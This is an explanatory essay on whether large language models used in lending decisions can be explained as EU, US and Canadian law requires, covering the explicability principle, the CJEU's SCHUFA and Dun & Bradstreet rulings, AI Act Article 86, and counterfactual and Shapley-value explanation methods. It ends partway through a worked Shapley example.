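# Can large language models meet demands for explanation, and what accountability requires when audits fall short

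## What explicability means, and why language models make it hard

Explicability is the principle in AI ethics that people should be able to understand how an AI system works, and that someone should be accountable for how it works. Expert groups, professional bodies and parliaments have included versions of it in their guidelines since about 2017, often calling it transparency or explainability. It matters most when an AI system helps make decisions about people, such as whether to grant them a loan, a job, a benefit or parole. Older decision software typically produced a score without reasons. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, strain the principle differently. They give well-written reasons on request, but a reader cannot tell from the writing whether those reasons had anything to do with the result.

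Suppose a lender buys access to a language model from a technology company. An applicant submits a form with her income and debts, three months of bank statements and a short letter about why she changed jobs. The lender's software passes these to the model with the lender's instructions. The model returns a recommendation to refuse the loan and a paragraph of reasons: her debts are high for her income, and she has held her present job for only five months. A loan officer reads the paragraph, agrees with it and refuses the loan. The technology company is the provider, the lender is the deployer, and the applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about.

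She might ask for an explanation, which is an account given to her of why the model or the lender reached this result. She might also ask for a justification, which is an account of why the refusal was right, or at least permitted, under the rules and values that govern lending. A fact can provide one without providing the other. Her five months in the job may have had no influence on the model's output and still be a good ground for refusal under the lender's policy. Or an odd phrase in her letter may have tipped the result, which would explain the refusal but not justify it.

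### Where the principle comes from

The term "explicability" entered AI ethics through AI4People, a European initiative of 2018 with a committee of twelve experts under the philosopher Luciano Floridi. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) counted 47 principles across six statements on AI, including the Asilomar principles, the Montreal Declaration and a report by a committee of the UK House of Lords. Most of them fit the four principles used in medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. All six documents also included the demand that people be able to understand AI decision-making and hold it to account, which the four principles did not cover. The committee therefore added explicability, which combines intelligibility, as an answer to "how does it work?", with accountability, as an answer to "who is responsible for the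 way it works?"

Floridi and Cowls (2019) restated the principle in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* and specified that systems should be intelligible to engineers and designers as well as to patients and customers. In both papers, explicability largely serves the other principles. People need some grasp of what a system does to tell whether it does good or harm, and they need to know how it would act in their place before they can sensibly hand over a decision. Justice requires someone to hold responsible after a bad outcome, which requires some idea of why it happened.

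Using one name for intelligibility and accountability hides the fact that the first concerns a machine and the second concerns people. A lender could supply either without the other. It could publish all its code without naming anyone who answers for refusals, or a director could take full responsibility for a system that no one understands. Floridi and colleagues recommend work on both. They want individuals to be able to get a "factual, direct, and clear explanation" of the decision-making process. They also want courts to be able to scrutinise algorithmic decisions, auditors to look for unfair bias, and injured people to have a route to redress that allocates accountability to humans or organisations.

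### A duty that other duties can outweigh

The founding papers leave open how binding the principle of explicability is. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, proposes treating it as a prima facie duty, which holds unless there are good reasons for another duty to prevail. Medical ethics treats its four principles the same way. The duty covers morally significant uses, chiefly those in which an algorithm assesses a person's capacities or character and the result affects her life. Loan applications are one of Cheon's examples. The duty does not require anyone to give the public an explanation of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program.

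Cheon lists several considerations that can outweigh the duty, including accuracy in medical diagnosis, speed in an emergency, and privacy when fully explaining a hiring decision would expose sensitive information. Cheon also suggests that less explicability may sometimes help fairness, because simple, interpretable models may rely on proxies for race or gender. This is harder to accept, because the harm would then come from the proxies, and hiding them would not remove it.

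Cheon also says that the legitimacy of any such trade-off depends on whether the people affected accept it, and loan applicants have less reason to accept it than patients do. A patient and her doctor both want the right diagnosis, so the patient has a reason to put up with an inscrutable tool that finds more tumours. Better prediction of defaults mainly benefits the lender. The applicant gets little from it, except perhaps avoiding a debt she could not repay.

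Writers on explicability have disagreed about whom it serves. The philosopher Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that it serves the person who uses the algorithm, who must be able to accept, disregard, challenge or overrule its output. Others said that it serves the person affected, who needs grounds for trust. Cheon argues that both are right. The loan officer needs to know what the system can and cannot do to make the decision her own. The applicant needs warranted trust, and a friendly paragraph may raise her confidence in the lender without giving her any reason for it. On the account that Cheon adopts, a trustworthy party is competent and also responds to someone's reliance on it. Software can be competent but cannot respond in that sense, so the applicant trusts or distrusts the whole arrangement of software, staff, tests and rules.

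Suppose the lender tells the applicant that her debt-to-income ratio was too high. Robbins would object that she does not know enough about lending to judge whether that ratio is a fair ground for refusal, so the explanation gives her no control and the lender need not provide it. Cheon replies that control is only one purpose of explicability, and that an explanation can be necessary for the applicant's judgement without being sufficient. This is correct, but it does not show what the explanation would do for her. She knows her own debts, so if the figure includes a loan that she paid off in the spring, she will immediately see a mistake that the loan officer would probably miss.

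Cheon distinguishes five roles in all, which map onto the loan case as follows.

| Role | In the loan case | What an explanation is for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Engineers at the provider | Finding the system's errors and limits, and correcting them |
| Deployer | The lender's management | Choosing whether to adopt the model, for which applications, and supervising its use |
| Human overseer | The loan officer | Accepting, changing or rejecting a recommendation |
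| Decision subject | The applicant | Checking the facts and grounds of the refusal, and contesting it if they are wrong |
| Regulator | The financial supervisor | Checking on the public's behalf that the lender keeps to the rules |

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that the same model may need to be explained differently to different groups. An engineer may want a trace of the model's internal computation, but the applicant has no use for one.

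### What the European guidelines propose when no explanation is available

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* adopted the term explicability. A High-Level Expert Group presented the guidelines in April 2019, after a consultation that drew more than 500 comments on a first draft. They have no legal force of their own. Two of their seven requirements are transparency, which includes explaining decisions in a way that suits the person concerned, and accountability, which includes auditability and accessible redress.

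The expert group said that decisions should be explainable "to the extent possible", but conceded that explaining why a model generated a particular output, and which combination of inputs contributed to it, "is not always possible". For these black-box models, it proposed traceability, auditability and open communication about the system's capabilities instead, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. In the group's view, how much explicability a use needs depends on the context and on how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be.

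For the lender, traceability would mean keeping a record of the model version, the instructions and the documents behind each refusal. Auditability would mean that an outside party could examine the system against a stated standard. Communication would mean telling applicants that a language model reads their papers and where it tends to make mistakes. A sensible lender would do all of this anyway, but none of it would explain to the applicant why the model recommended refusal. The expert group, writing more than three years before ChatGPT, thus expected some demands for explanation to go unmet and other measures to take their place. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* similarly qualifies its call for plain information about the data behind a system with "where feasible and useful" and consistency with the state of the art.

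Neither document settles how large this remainder is. For language models the answer depends on how they produce text.

### How a language model writes its paragraph

A language model computes how likely each possible next piece of a given text is. Software then repeats that computation many times.

1. The software cuts the input (the lender's instructions, the form, the statements, the letter) into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers.
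2. These lists pass through many layers of arithmetic. In each layer an operation called attention updates a token's numbers with information from the tokens before it.
3. The last layer yields a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary.
4. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and starts again.

Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, give the standard formula for attention:

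$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Q, K and V are the tokens' numbers after multiplication by three tables of weights, and d is the length of the lists in Q and K. The product QKᵀ gives a score for how strongly each token should draw on each other token. The softmax function turns these scores into shares that add up to one, and Z is the average of the contents of V, weighted by those shares. No single step is mysterious, and anyone with the weights can carry out the calculation.

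A large language model is hard to explain because no engineer chose the values of its billions of weights. A training procedure adjusted them gradually until the model predicted the next token well across an enormous body of text, and further training on human judgements then shaped its answers. The model contains no line of code that sets a limit on debt. According to a briefing on explainable AI hosted on the website of the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, such systems learn in training what programmers wrote into older software, and their own engineers may not fully understand what goes on inside them.

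Sampling means that the same application can get different recommendations. Suppose that, when it reaches the recommendation, the model gives "refuse" a probability of 60% and "approve" 40%. Then four runs in ten would recommend approval. Most systems have a setting called temperature that widens or narrows the gap between these probabilities. Halving it from its standard value squares the two probabilities and rescales them, which gives about 69% and 31%. At a temperature close to zero, nearly every run recommends refusal. The lender's choice of setting therefore changes the applicant's chances even if the application stays the same.

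The model generates its paragraph of reasons through the same loop. Once it has written "refuse", it continues with tokens that training has made likely after a refusal, such as the high debts and short time in a job that loan officers usually cite. An explanation is plausible if its reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it correctly reports what produced the output. The applicant's paragraph is plausible. It may also be faithful, since attention gives the model access to the application and to its own earlier calculations while it generates the reasons. But nothing in the procedure guarantees this, and Atakishiyev and colleagues consider it unsettled whether the reasoning that models show to users matches what produced their outputs. A complete printout of the arithmetic would be entirely faithful, but it wouldn't help the applicant or the lender's staff understand the decision.

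### Why this is harder than explaining a credit score

A simple points-based scorecard with ten inputs, by contrast, shows the lender why an applicant failed. Suppose she loses 40 points for her debts and 15 for her time in the job, and misses the pass mark by 20. The lender can see from the scorecard that she lost the most points for her debts and would have passed with half that penalty.

The language model's input is the whole file rather than a sheet of ten items. That includes the tone of the letter, the order of the documents and the name of her employer, and we may not know what the training text said about that employer. The lender's own instructions are also input. Two letters that state the same facts in different words are different inputs, and they may lead to different recommendations. The output is open-ended too. A scorecard gives a number, while the model may write "refuse",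 or "refuse unless a relative guarantees the loan", or three hedged sentences that a loan officer takes as a refusal, and it isn't obvious which part of that the explanation should cover.

It can also be unclear which run, and which model, the lender is explaining. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for governing explanations in AI systems already in use, cites random variation as a reason measures that work for tabular data do not carry over to language models, and adds that model updates may, by design, change how a model explains itself. If the provider replaces the model without notice, the lender may be unable in March to reproduce a refusal from January, even though it still has a stored copy of the output.

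The provider may also keep the weights and training data secret. OpenAI and Google do this with GPT-5 and Gemini, whereas Meta and DeepSeek have released the weights of some of their models. Secrecy is a different problem from complexity. Cheon, following Jenna Burrell, distinguishes deliberate secrecy, the reader's lack of technical training, and a mismatch between the mathematics of these systems and the kind of meaning people can follow. A contract or court order can end secrecy, and an expert can help with the technical reading, but neither removes the mismatch. Opacity in the strict sense is this mismatch, which prevents people from following how a system gets from input to output even when they have full access to it. A lender that downloaded an open model would have every weight and still could not say why the applicant failed.

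*Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025) describes a way to govern opacity by reducing what is accidental, setting bounds on what is irreducible and leaving the rest to institutional oversight. Researchers do not yet know how much of the opacity is accidental. The field of interpretability, which studies a model's internal computation in terms that people can understand, aims to increase the share that can be reduced. Meanwhile, organisations already use these models. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) describes opacity in bail, benefit and medical decisions as an institutional and legal problem as well as a technical one.

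People who agree on most of these facts still draw four different conclusions from them.

- Language models can be explained well enough for the purposes that law and ethics have in mind, if one combines the available methods with care.
- Organisations should keep models that nobody can explain out of high-stakes decisions, a view close to that of the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that explanations constructed after the fact are unstable and often unfaithful.
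- Tested performance can do the work that explanation was supposed to do, as it does for a medicine whose mechanism is unknown.
- The people who use the model must justify the decision with reasons of their own and answer for it to others, whatever the model can or cannot show.

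## What the law requires to be explained

In the European Union, the applicant in the loan case may have three separate rights to an explanation. One comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, another from a directive on consumer credit, and the third from the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems. They differ in which decisions they cover and in what the lender must explain.

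| | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Consumer credit directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on a high-risk AI system's output, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
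| Who must explain | The controller, meaning the organisation that determines why and how to process the data | The creditor | The deployer |
| What it must explain | The logic involved, and the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision | The AI system's role in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision |
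| Date of application | May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | 2 August 2026 on paper, with doubtful effect before December 2027 |

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, authorised by law or based on their explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person demand human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

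For years lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation of a particular decision. Neither article uses the word "explanation". It appears in recital 71, part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the regulation but creates no duties. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR therefore required only general information about how a system works. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, ruled against that view in 2025.

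The European Union's *Directive on credit agreements for consumers* (2023) replaces a 2008 directive. Its Article 18(8) has a much lower threshold than the GDPR, because the assessment need only involve automated processing. The applicant can rely on Article 18(8) no matter how much the loan officer contributed. She can also give the lender her own view and ask it to review the assessment and the decision. Member states implement the directive through national laws, so the exact wording will vary by country.

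*Article 86* of the European Union's AI Act covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, with one category excepted. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, a notice from Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation. As worded, the article requires the lender to explain what part the model played and what the decision rested on, but not how the model arrived at its recommendation. The right applies only to the extent that no other EU law already provides it. For a private borrower, the credit directive should already provide most of it. Article 86 would matter more to a self-employed person who borrows for her business, because she is not acting as a consumer.

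### SCHUFA: when a score counts as a decision

The loan officer in the running case makes the final decision, so the lender might argue that Article 22 does not apply. The German credit agency SCHUFA tried a similar argument in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call *SCHUFA*.

SCHUFA sells banks and other clients scores that predict whether people will meet their payment commitments. It sent a lender negative information about a woman identified in the judgment as OQ, and the lender then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and outlined how it calculates scores, but refused to reveal which elements it had taken into account and how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

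The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court worried about a gap in the law. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ information about the logic behind her score. The bank would have to, but it could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score. The court therefore asked the CJEU whether producing a score is already an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

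The CJEU answered yes. It broke Article 22 down into three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The Court read this term broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability that someone will repay.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing, as SCHUFA's scoring did.
3. It must have legal effects or affect the person similarly significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases, and the CJEU considered this enough.

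The Court said a narrower reading would let companies circumvent Article 22 by calling the score a preparatory step. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception applied. The Court left the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether German law supplied a valid exception.

By the same logic, a language model's recommendation could count as the decision if the lender's officers follow it nearly every time. The Court gave no percentage, and it was worried about circumvention in a three-party arrangement, where one company produces the score and another uses it. Extending the ruling to a recommendation that the lender generates itself is an inference, though a natural one. The European data protection authorities had already said in 2018 guidelines that a company cannot avoid Article 22 through token human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change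 the result.

The practical problem in SCHUFA also recurs in a new form. The lender now owes the explanation, but the provider built the model, and even the provider may not be able to say why the model produced "refuse".

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the explanation must contain

SCHUFA established when a person can demand information about the logic of a decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what that person must then receive.

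A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet had rated her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order, again citing trade secrets, and lost in October 2019, when the Federal Administrative Court found that it had not given CK enough information to understand how her score was produced. It had told her, among other things, that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting".

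That ruling became final, but it got CK nothing. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, thought that Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough. CK went to court once more, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the company actually owed her. The expert's minimum was:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
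- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

The information that Dun & Bradstreet gave CK showed that she had very good credit standing, but the profile behind the refusal had rated her unable to afford €10 a month. The explanation she received was apparently unfaithful to the actual assessment.

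The CJEU held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to obtain the result. The company must give this explanation in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this standard. The Court thus did not adopt the expert's list, whose second item was the formula.

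The Court also suggested that the judges in Vienna could find it sufficiently transparent to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. For a scorecard, this is a simple calculation. With a language model, the lender would have to run each altered file many times, because even an unchanged file can get different recommendations on different runs.

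The Court held that the complexity of the operations does not relieve a company of its duty to explain, whereas the European Commission's expert group had accepted substitutes such as traceability. The Court did not say what should happen if nobody can explain a system. A lender using such a system could hardly go on making fully automated refusals, since it would breach Article 15 each time an applicant asked for an explanation.

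The Court also limited the trade secrecy defence. A company that considers the information secret must hand it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The Court therefore ruled out an Austrian provision that denied access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. For the lender, this could mean giving a judge its instructions to the model and its test results. The lender can't hand over the weights of a model it only rents, but under the GDPR, supervisory authorities can also demand information directly from processors, the firms that handle data on a controller's behalf. The technology company may be one of them.

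### Two readings of the judgment

People can still disagree about how much the lender must say. On an undemanding reading, it need only describe the procedure and the data. It could write that it gave a language model the applicant's form, bank statements and letter, told it to compare her debts with her income and consider how stable her employment was, and then had an employee check the recommendation. On a demanding reading, the lender must give the actual reasons it refused this applicant.

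The undemanding reading has some support in the text. The formal ruling refers to procedure and principles but does not mention reasons for an individual result. The CJEU also relied on the 2018 guidelines, which call for simple ways of conveying the rationale or the criteria and "not necessarily a complex explanation of the algorithms used". In one passage, the English version of the judgment requires only that the person understand which of her data the system used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must understand how the system used them, but a press release is not binding.

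The demanding reading fits the Court's reasoning better. According to the judgment, the main purpose of the right is to let people contest decisions, and they cannot do that properly without understanding "the reasons which led to that decision". The Court spoke of "a genuine right to an explanation" that covers both how the mechanism works and its result. An applicant who learns only that the lender looked at her debts and her employment does not know which of the two to dispute.

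The choice between the readings makes little difference for a scorecard, because a lender that truthfully sets out the points and the applicant's data has also explained why she failed. The choice matters with a language model, because the lender can describe its papers, its instructions and its officer's role without knowing why the output was "refuse".

The model's instructions may also differ from the principles actually applied. The lender may have told the model to ignore the applicant's employer, and the employer's name may have influenced the output anyway. Literally, the procedure actually applied is arithmetic with billions of weights, which the Court has already ruled out as an explanation. The Court was considering a conventional credit score and assumed that someone could state the principles behind it. What it would accept for a system whose principles nobody wrote down remains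 open.

### Whether the explanation has to be accurate

The legal scholar Ljubiša Metikoš has criticised the GDPR's right to an explanation as a "procedural sedative" because, in his view, it does not entitle people to an accurate one. An applicant might be reassured by an account that has little to do with how her application was decided.

The Vienna court had raised almost the same problem when it asked the CJEU whether the information must be full enough for CK to determine that her rating had really come about as described. Otherwise, it said, every company could supply incorrect information and the right would be useless. The CJEU answered only part of this question. It pointed out that the right of access lets people check whether their personal data are correct, but it did not say how they could check whether the explanation is correct.

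Metikoš is therefore right that the applicant has no assured means of verification, but the lender still may not tell her anything it likes. It must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", so an account of principles it did not apply would not comply. The Court also held that if the Vienna judges found a difference between the good result Dun & Bradstreet had reported and the bad one it had used, the company would have to explain it. The GDPR also requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that they process data lawfully, fairly and transparently, as the CJEU had already noted in SCHUFA. A supervisory authority could therefore ask the lender to show that its account is true, and the applicant would not have to prove it false.

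The lender would find it very hard to show this for a paragraph that a language model wrote. CK at least had a clue that something was wrong, because a refusal is surprising after a glowing credit report. The loan applicant has no such clue. The model wrote her reasons after it wrote "refuse", so they will nearly always fit that decision, whether or not they are true.

In *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (2025), Metikoš and Jef Ausloos survey how courts and data protection authorities across the EU have handled disputes over the GDPR's right to an explanation. These disputes concern which decisions the right covers, what companies must disclose, and how to balance disclosure against competing interests such as trade secrets. They argue that Article 86 of the AI Act leaves similar questions unanswered, so the GDPR cases are a useful guide to the disputes likely to arise under it.

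The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided a well-known dispute about coverage in April 2023. Uber had cut drivers off from its app for suspected fraud and said that employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown this review to be more than symbolic. It therefore treated the decisions as fully automated, which entitled the drivers to demand information about them. A lender whose officers routinely approve a model's recommendations would face the same question of whether its records show more than symbolic review.

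### Whether the 2026 Omnibus moved Article 86

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national supervisory structures were behind schedule. For the systems listed in Annex III, including those for credit assessment, these duties now start on 2 December 2027.

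The Digital Omnibus did not postpone Article 86 of the AI Act, so the article has applied since 2 August 2026. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and none of the amendments changes its text. Two legal briefings, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), also give that date for everything the Omnibus did not postpone, though neither settles what this means for Article 86 in practice.

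The right to an explanation under Article 86 may mean very little for now. It applies only if a system is high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the part of Chapter III that does not apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which is already published.

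She would find it harder to overcome Article 111(2), which the Omnibus also amended. It applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the new date only if the systems' design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* calls this a grace period, but for private companies it has no end date. Read literally, it would allow a lender that started using its system in 2026 to refuse someone in 2029 without owing her an explanation under Article 86. Much would then depend on whether replacing the underlying language model with a newer one, as lenders will often do, counts as a significant change in design. The amended article does not specify this.

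### Reasons for refusal in the United States, and model risk in Canada

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give a refused applicant an adverse-action notice within 30 days of receiving her completed application. The notice must either state the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell her that she can ask for them. A lender can't satisfy this requirement by saying only that she fell short of its internal standards or missed a qualifying score.

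Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". US law thus explicitly requires the accuracy that Metikoš finds missing from the GDPR. In other respects it requires less. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. Even for a notice this short, a lender using a language model would need to know which reasons were true. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. This was guidance, which an agency can withdraw, but the duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation.

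Under Canada's Guideline E-23, the lender answers to its supervisor. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises banks and insurers, published the final version in September 2025, to take effect on 1 May 2027. It sets out how institutions should manage the risk that their models, including AI models, produce wrong results or that staff misuse them. Institutions should keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each, have people independent of the developers validate them, and monitor them in use. These steps could improve the lender's decisions, but the guideline gives the applicant no right to ask about the decision on her application.

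### What the lender would have to tell the applicant

Suppose that the lender refuses the applicant in December 2026, when the credit directive's rules will apply, and that its loan officers follow the model in nearly every case. If the recommendation therefore counts as an automated decision under the GDPR, she can ask the lender to tell her:

- that it makes such decisions by automated means, and what consequences the refusal has for her
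- which of her data the system used, including whether the model received the whole letter and the name of her employer
- what criteria the system actually applied to those data and, on the demanding reading, which of them led to her refusal
- possibly, how much lower her debts would have had to be for a different result

Under the credit directive the lender would owe her an explanation of the assessment even if its officers often overruled the model. She can ask for:

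- what the lender concluded about her ability to repay, and on what grounds
- the logic and the risks of the automated processing, which for a language model ought to include the risk that the same file gets a different recommendation on another day
- how much the recommendation contributed to the refusal

The lender must also let her reply and have a person review the result. If she says the debt figure includes a loan she paid off in the spring, someone has to look into it.

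Article 86 probably does not help her yet. If it did, the lender would have to explain that a language model had read her file and recommended refusal, and what the loan officer did with that recommendation. It would also have to explain that the main elements of the decision were her debts and her short time in the job. To describe the model's role honestly, the lender would need to add that loan officers almost always follow its recommendations.

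The lender can find most of these answers in its own records, if it has kept them. It knows which documents it sent to the model, what instructions it wrote and how often its officers disagreed. But the records will not show which facts in her file led to the recommendation, and she is entitled to know that too under the demanding reading of the GDPR.

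## The view that language models can be explained well enough

Many researchers in explainable AI, which develops methods for making AI systems understandable, think the lender can learn enough about why the model recommended refusal, even though the lender's records do not show this. The lender can change the file to see whether the recommendation changes, and estimate how much each fact contributed. With help from someone who has access to the model's weights, it can also examine the model's internal computation. None of these methods gives a complete explanation, but supporters of this view point out that hardly any useful explanation of anything is complete.

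### Why complexity need not rule out explanation

Any explanation of a language model that a person can follow must leave out nearly all of the model's billions of calculations. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024), a blog post, argues that such an explanation can still be true, which some critics deny. A driver can truthfully say that her engine died because she forgot the clutch, without mentioning any of the physics or chemistry. Physicists use the ideal gas law to explain how gases behave, although it ignores the size of molecules and the attraction between them. According to the post, leaving something out makes an explanation false only if it changes the answer.

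According to the post, a good answer identifies the "ideal point of intervention", the change to the input that would have led to the result the person wanted. If owing €3,000 less would have turned "refuse" into "approve", then the applicant's debts explain the refusal, whatever happened in the model's layers. The post admits that "ideal" depends on the person. Some people can easily double a down payment, but most can't.

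Supporters can also point to the law, which requires less than a full causal account. The CJEU ruled out a complex formula as an explanation, and a US adverse-action notice need only give the principal reasons. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) treats an explanation as an answer to a question, asked or implied, that helps someone understand. It adds that a legal explanation can address an average customer rather than each individual. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025) likewise defines explainability relative to an audience.

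The comparison with physics has a weak point. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law fails, for instance at very high pressure, and can check it against measurements. The lender does not know even roughly when a simplified account of its model fails. According to the Cardiff University post, this concern is reasonable, but addressing it is difficult rather than impossible. Whether that is right depends on how well the available methods work.

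### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a lender who refused a loan to someone earning £30,000 but would have approved it if they had earned £45,000. They proposed this kind of explanation because they doubted that people could ever understand a large network's internal logic. Such networks already had more than ten million parameters in 2017, while human working memory holds about seven items. A counterfactual avoids this problem because it describes only how the output depends on facts outside the model.

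To find one, a program searches for an altered input x′ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered input, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, y′ is the desired output, and d measures the distance between x and x′. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises large changes to the input. The program raises λ, the weight on the first term, until the output is close enough to y′.

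The result depends heavily on d. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies, then adding up the results. A €1,000 change counts for little if incomes in the data differ by tens of thousands. With this measure, most features also tend to stay unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

Wachter and colleagues tried several distance measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, previous grades and entrance exam scores. With a simple squared distance, the counterfactuals included a race of 0.3, although race was coded only as 0 or 1. When they allowed only 0 or 1 for race, the counterfactuals included previous grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Their recommended measure gave sensible statements, such as "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score". For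 both Black students in the examples, the counterfactual included being white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn, however, that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race did not matter.

An income is a number, so the meaning of "smallest" is fairly clear, but it is much less clear for the applicant's letter. Changing "five months" to "five years" alters one word and transforms her employment history, while deleting "unfortunately" also alters one word but changes no fact about her. If that deletion flipped the recommendation, it would be the smallest change by word count and would reveal an alarming flaw in the model, but it would give her neither a reason that could justify the refusal nor useful advice.

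Wachter and colleagues discuss a similar problem with images, where changes too slight for people to see can make a network assign a completely different label. They suspect that the altered images fall just outside the range of real ones, and they call for more research before anyone relies on counterfactuals for such data. The closest existing work they found dealt with text, but it could explain a document's classification only by removing words, not by adding them.

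The lender also has to keep the file consistent. If it lowers the debt on the form but leaves the old loan repayments in the bank statements, the contradiction may affect the model's output. A realistic alternative would change the form, the statements and perhaps the letter together, a large edit to the text that represents one change in the applicant's life.

It therefore makes sense for the lender to measure "smallest" in facts about the applicant rather than in words. Its staff could list the facts that might matter, write a consistent file for each alternative and run each file many times. Suppose the original file gets "approve" in 20 of 100 runs, and a version with €3,000 less debt gets it in 70. The lender can tell her that owing €3,000 less would have made approval much more likely, but not certain. This is close to the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet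 Austria*. However, the staff will find only the influences they think to test. To detect the effect of an odd phrase in the letter, they would also have to try versions that state the same facts in different words.

### Feature attribution

The applicant might also ask how much each fact contributed. Feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its share in the output. Many such methods use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Lundberg and Lee adapted the Shapley value into a method called SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They showed that six existing methods belong to one family, and that only one way of attributing an output within this family satisfies a set of desirable properties.

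With n features, the share of feature i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

N is the set of all features, S is any group of features without i, and v(S) is the model's output when it is given only the features in S. The term in square brackets is the change in output when i is added to S. The fraction weights the groups so that the sum is the average change over every order in which the features could be added.

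Suppose a simplified file contains two unfavourable facts, a low income and a gap between jobs, which can be shown in either order. The probability of approval is 0.50 with neither fact shown, 0.40 with only the low income, 0.35 with only the job gap and 0.10 with both.

| Order | Effect of low income | Effect of job gap |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then gap | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 | 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30 |
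| Gap first, then income | 0.10 − 0.35 = −0.25 | 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.175 | −0.225 |

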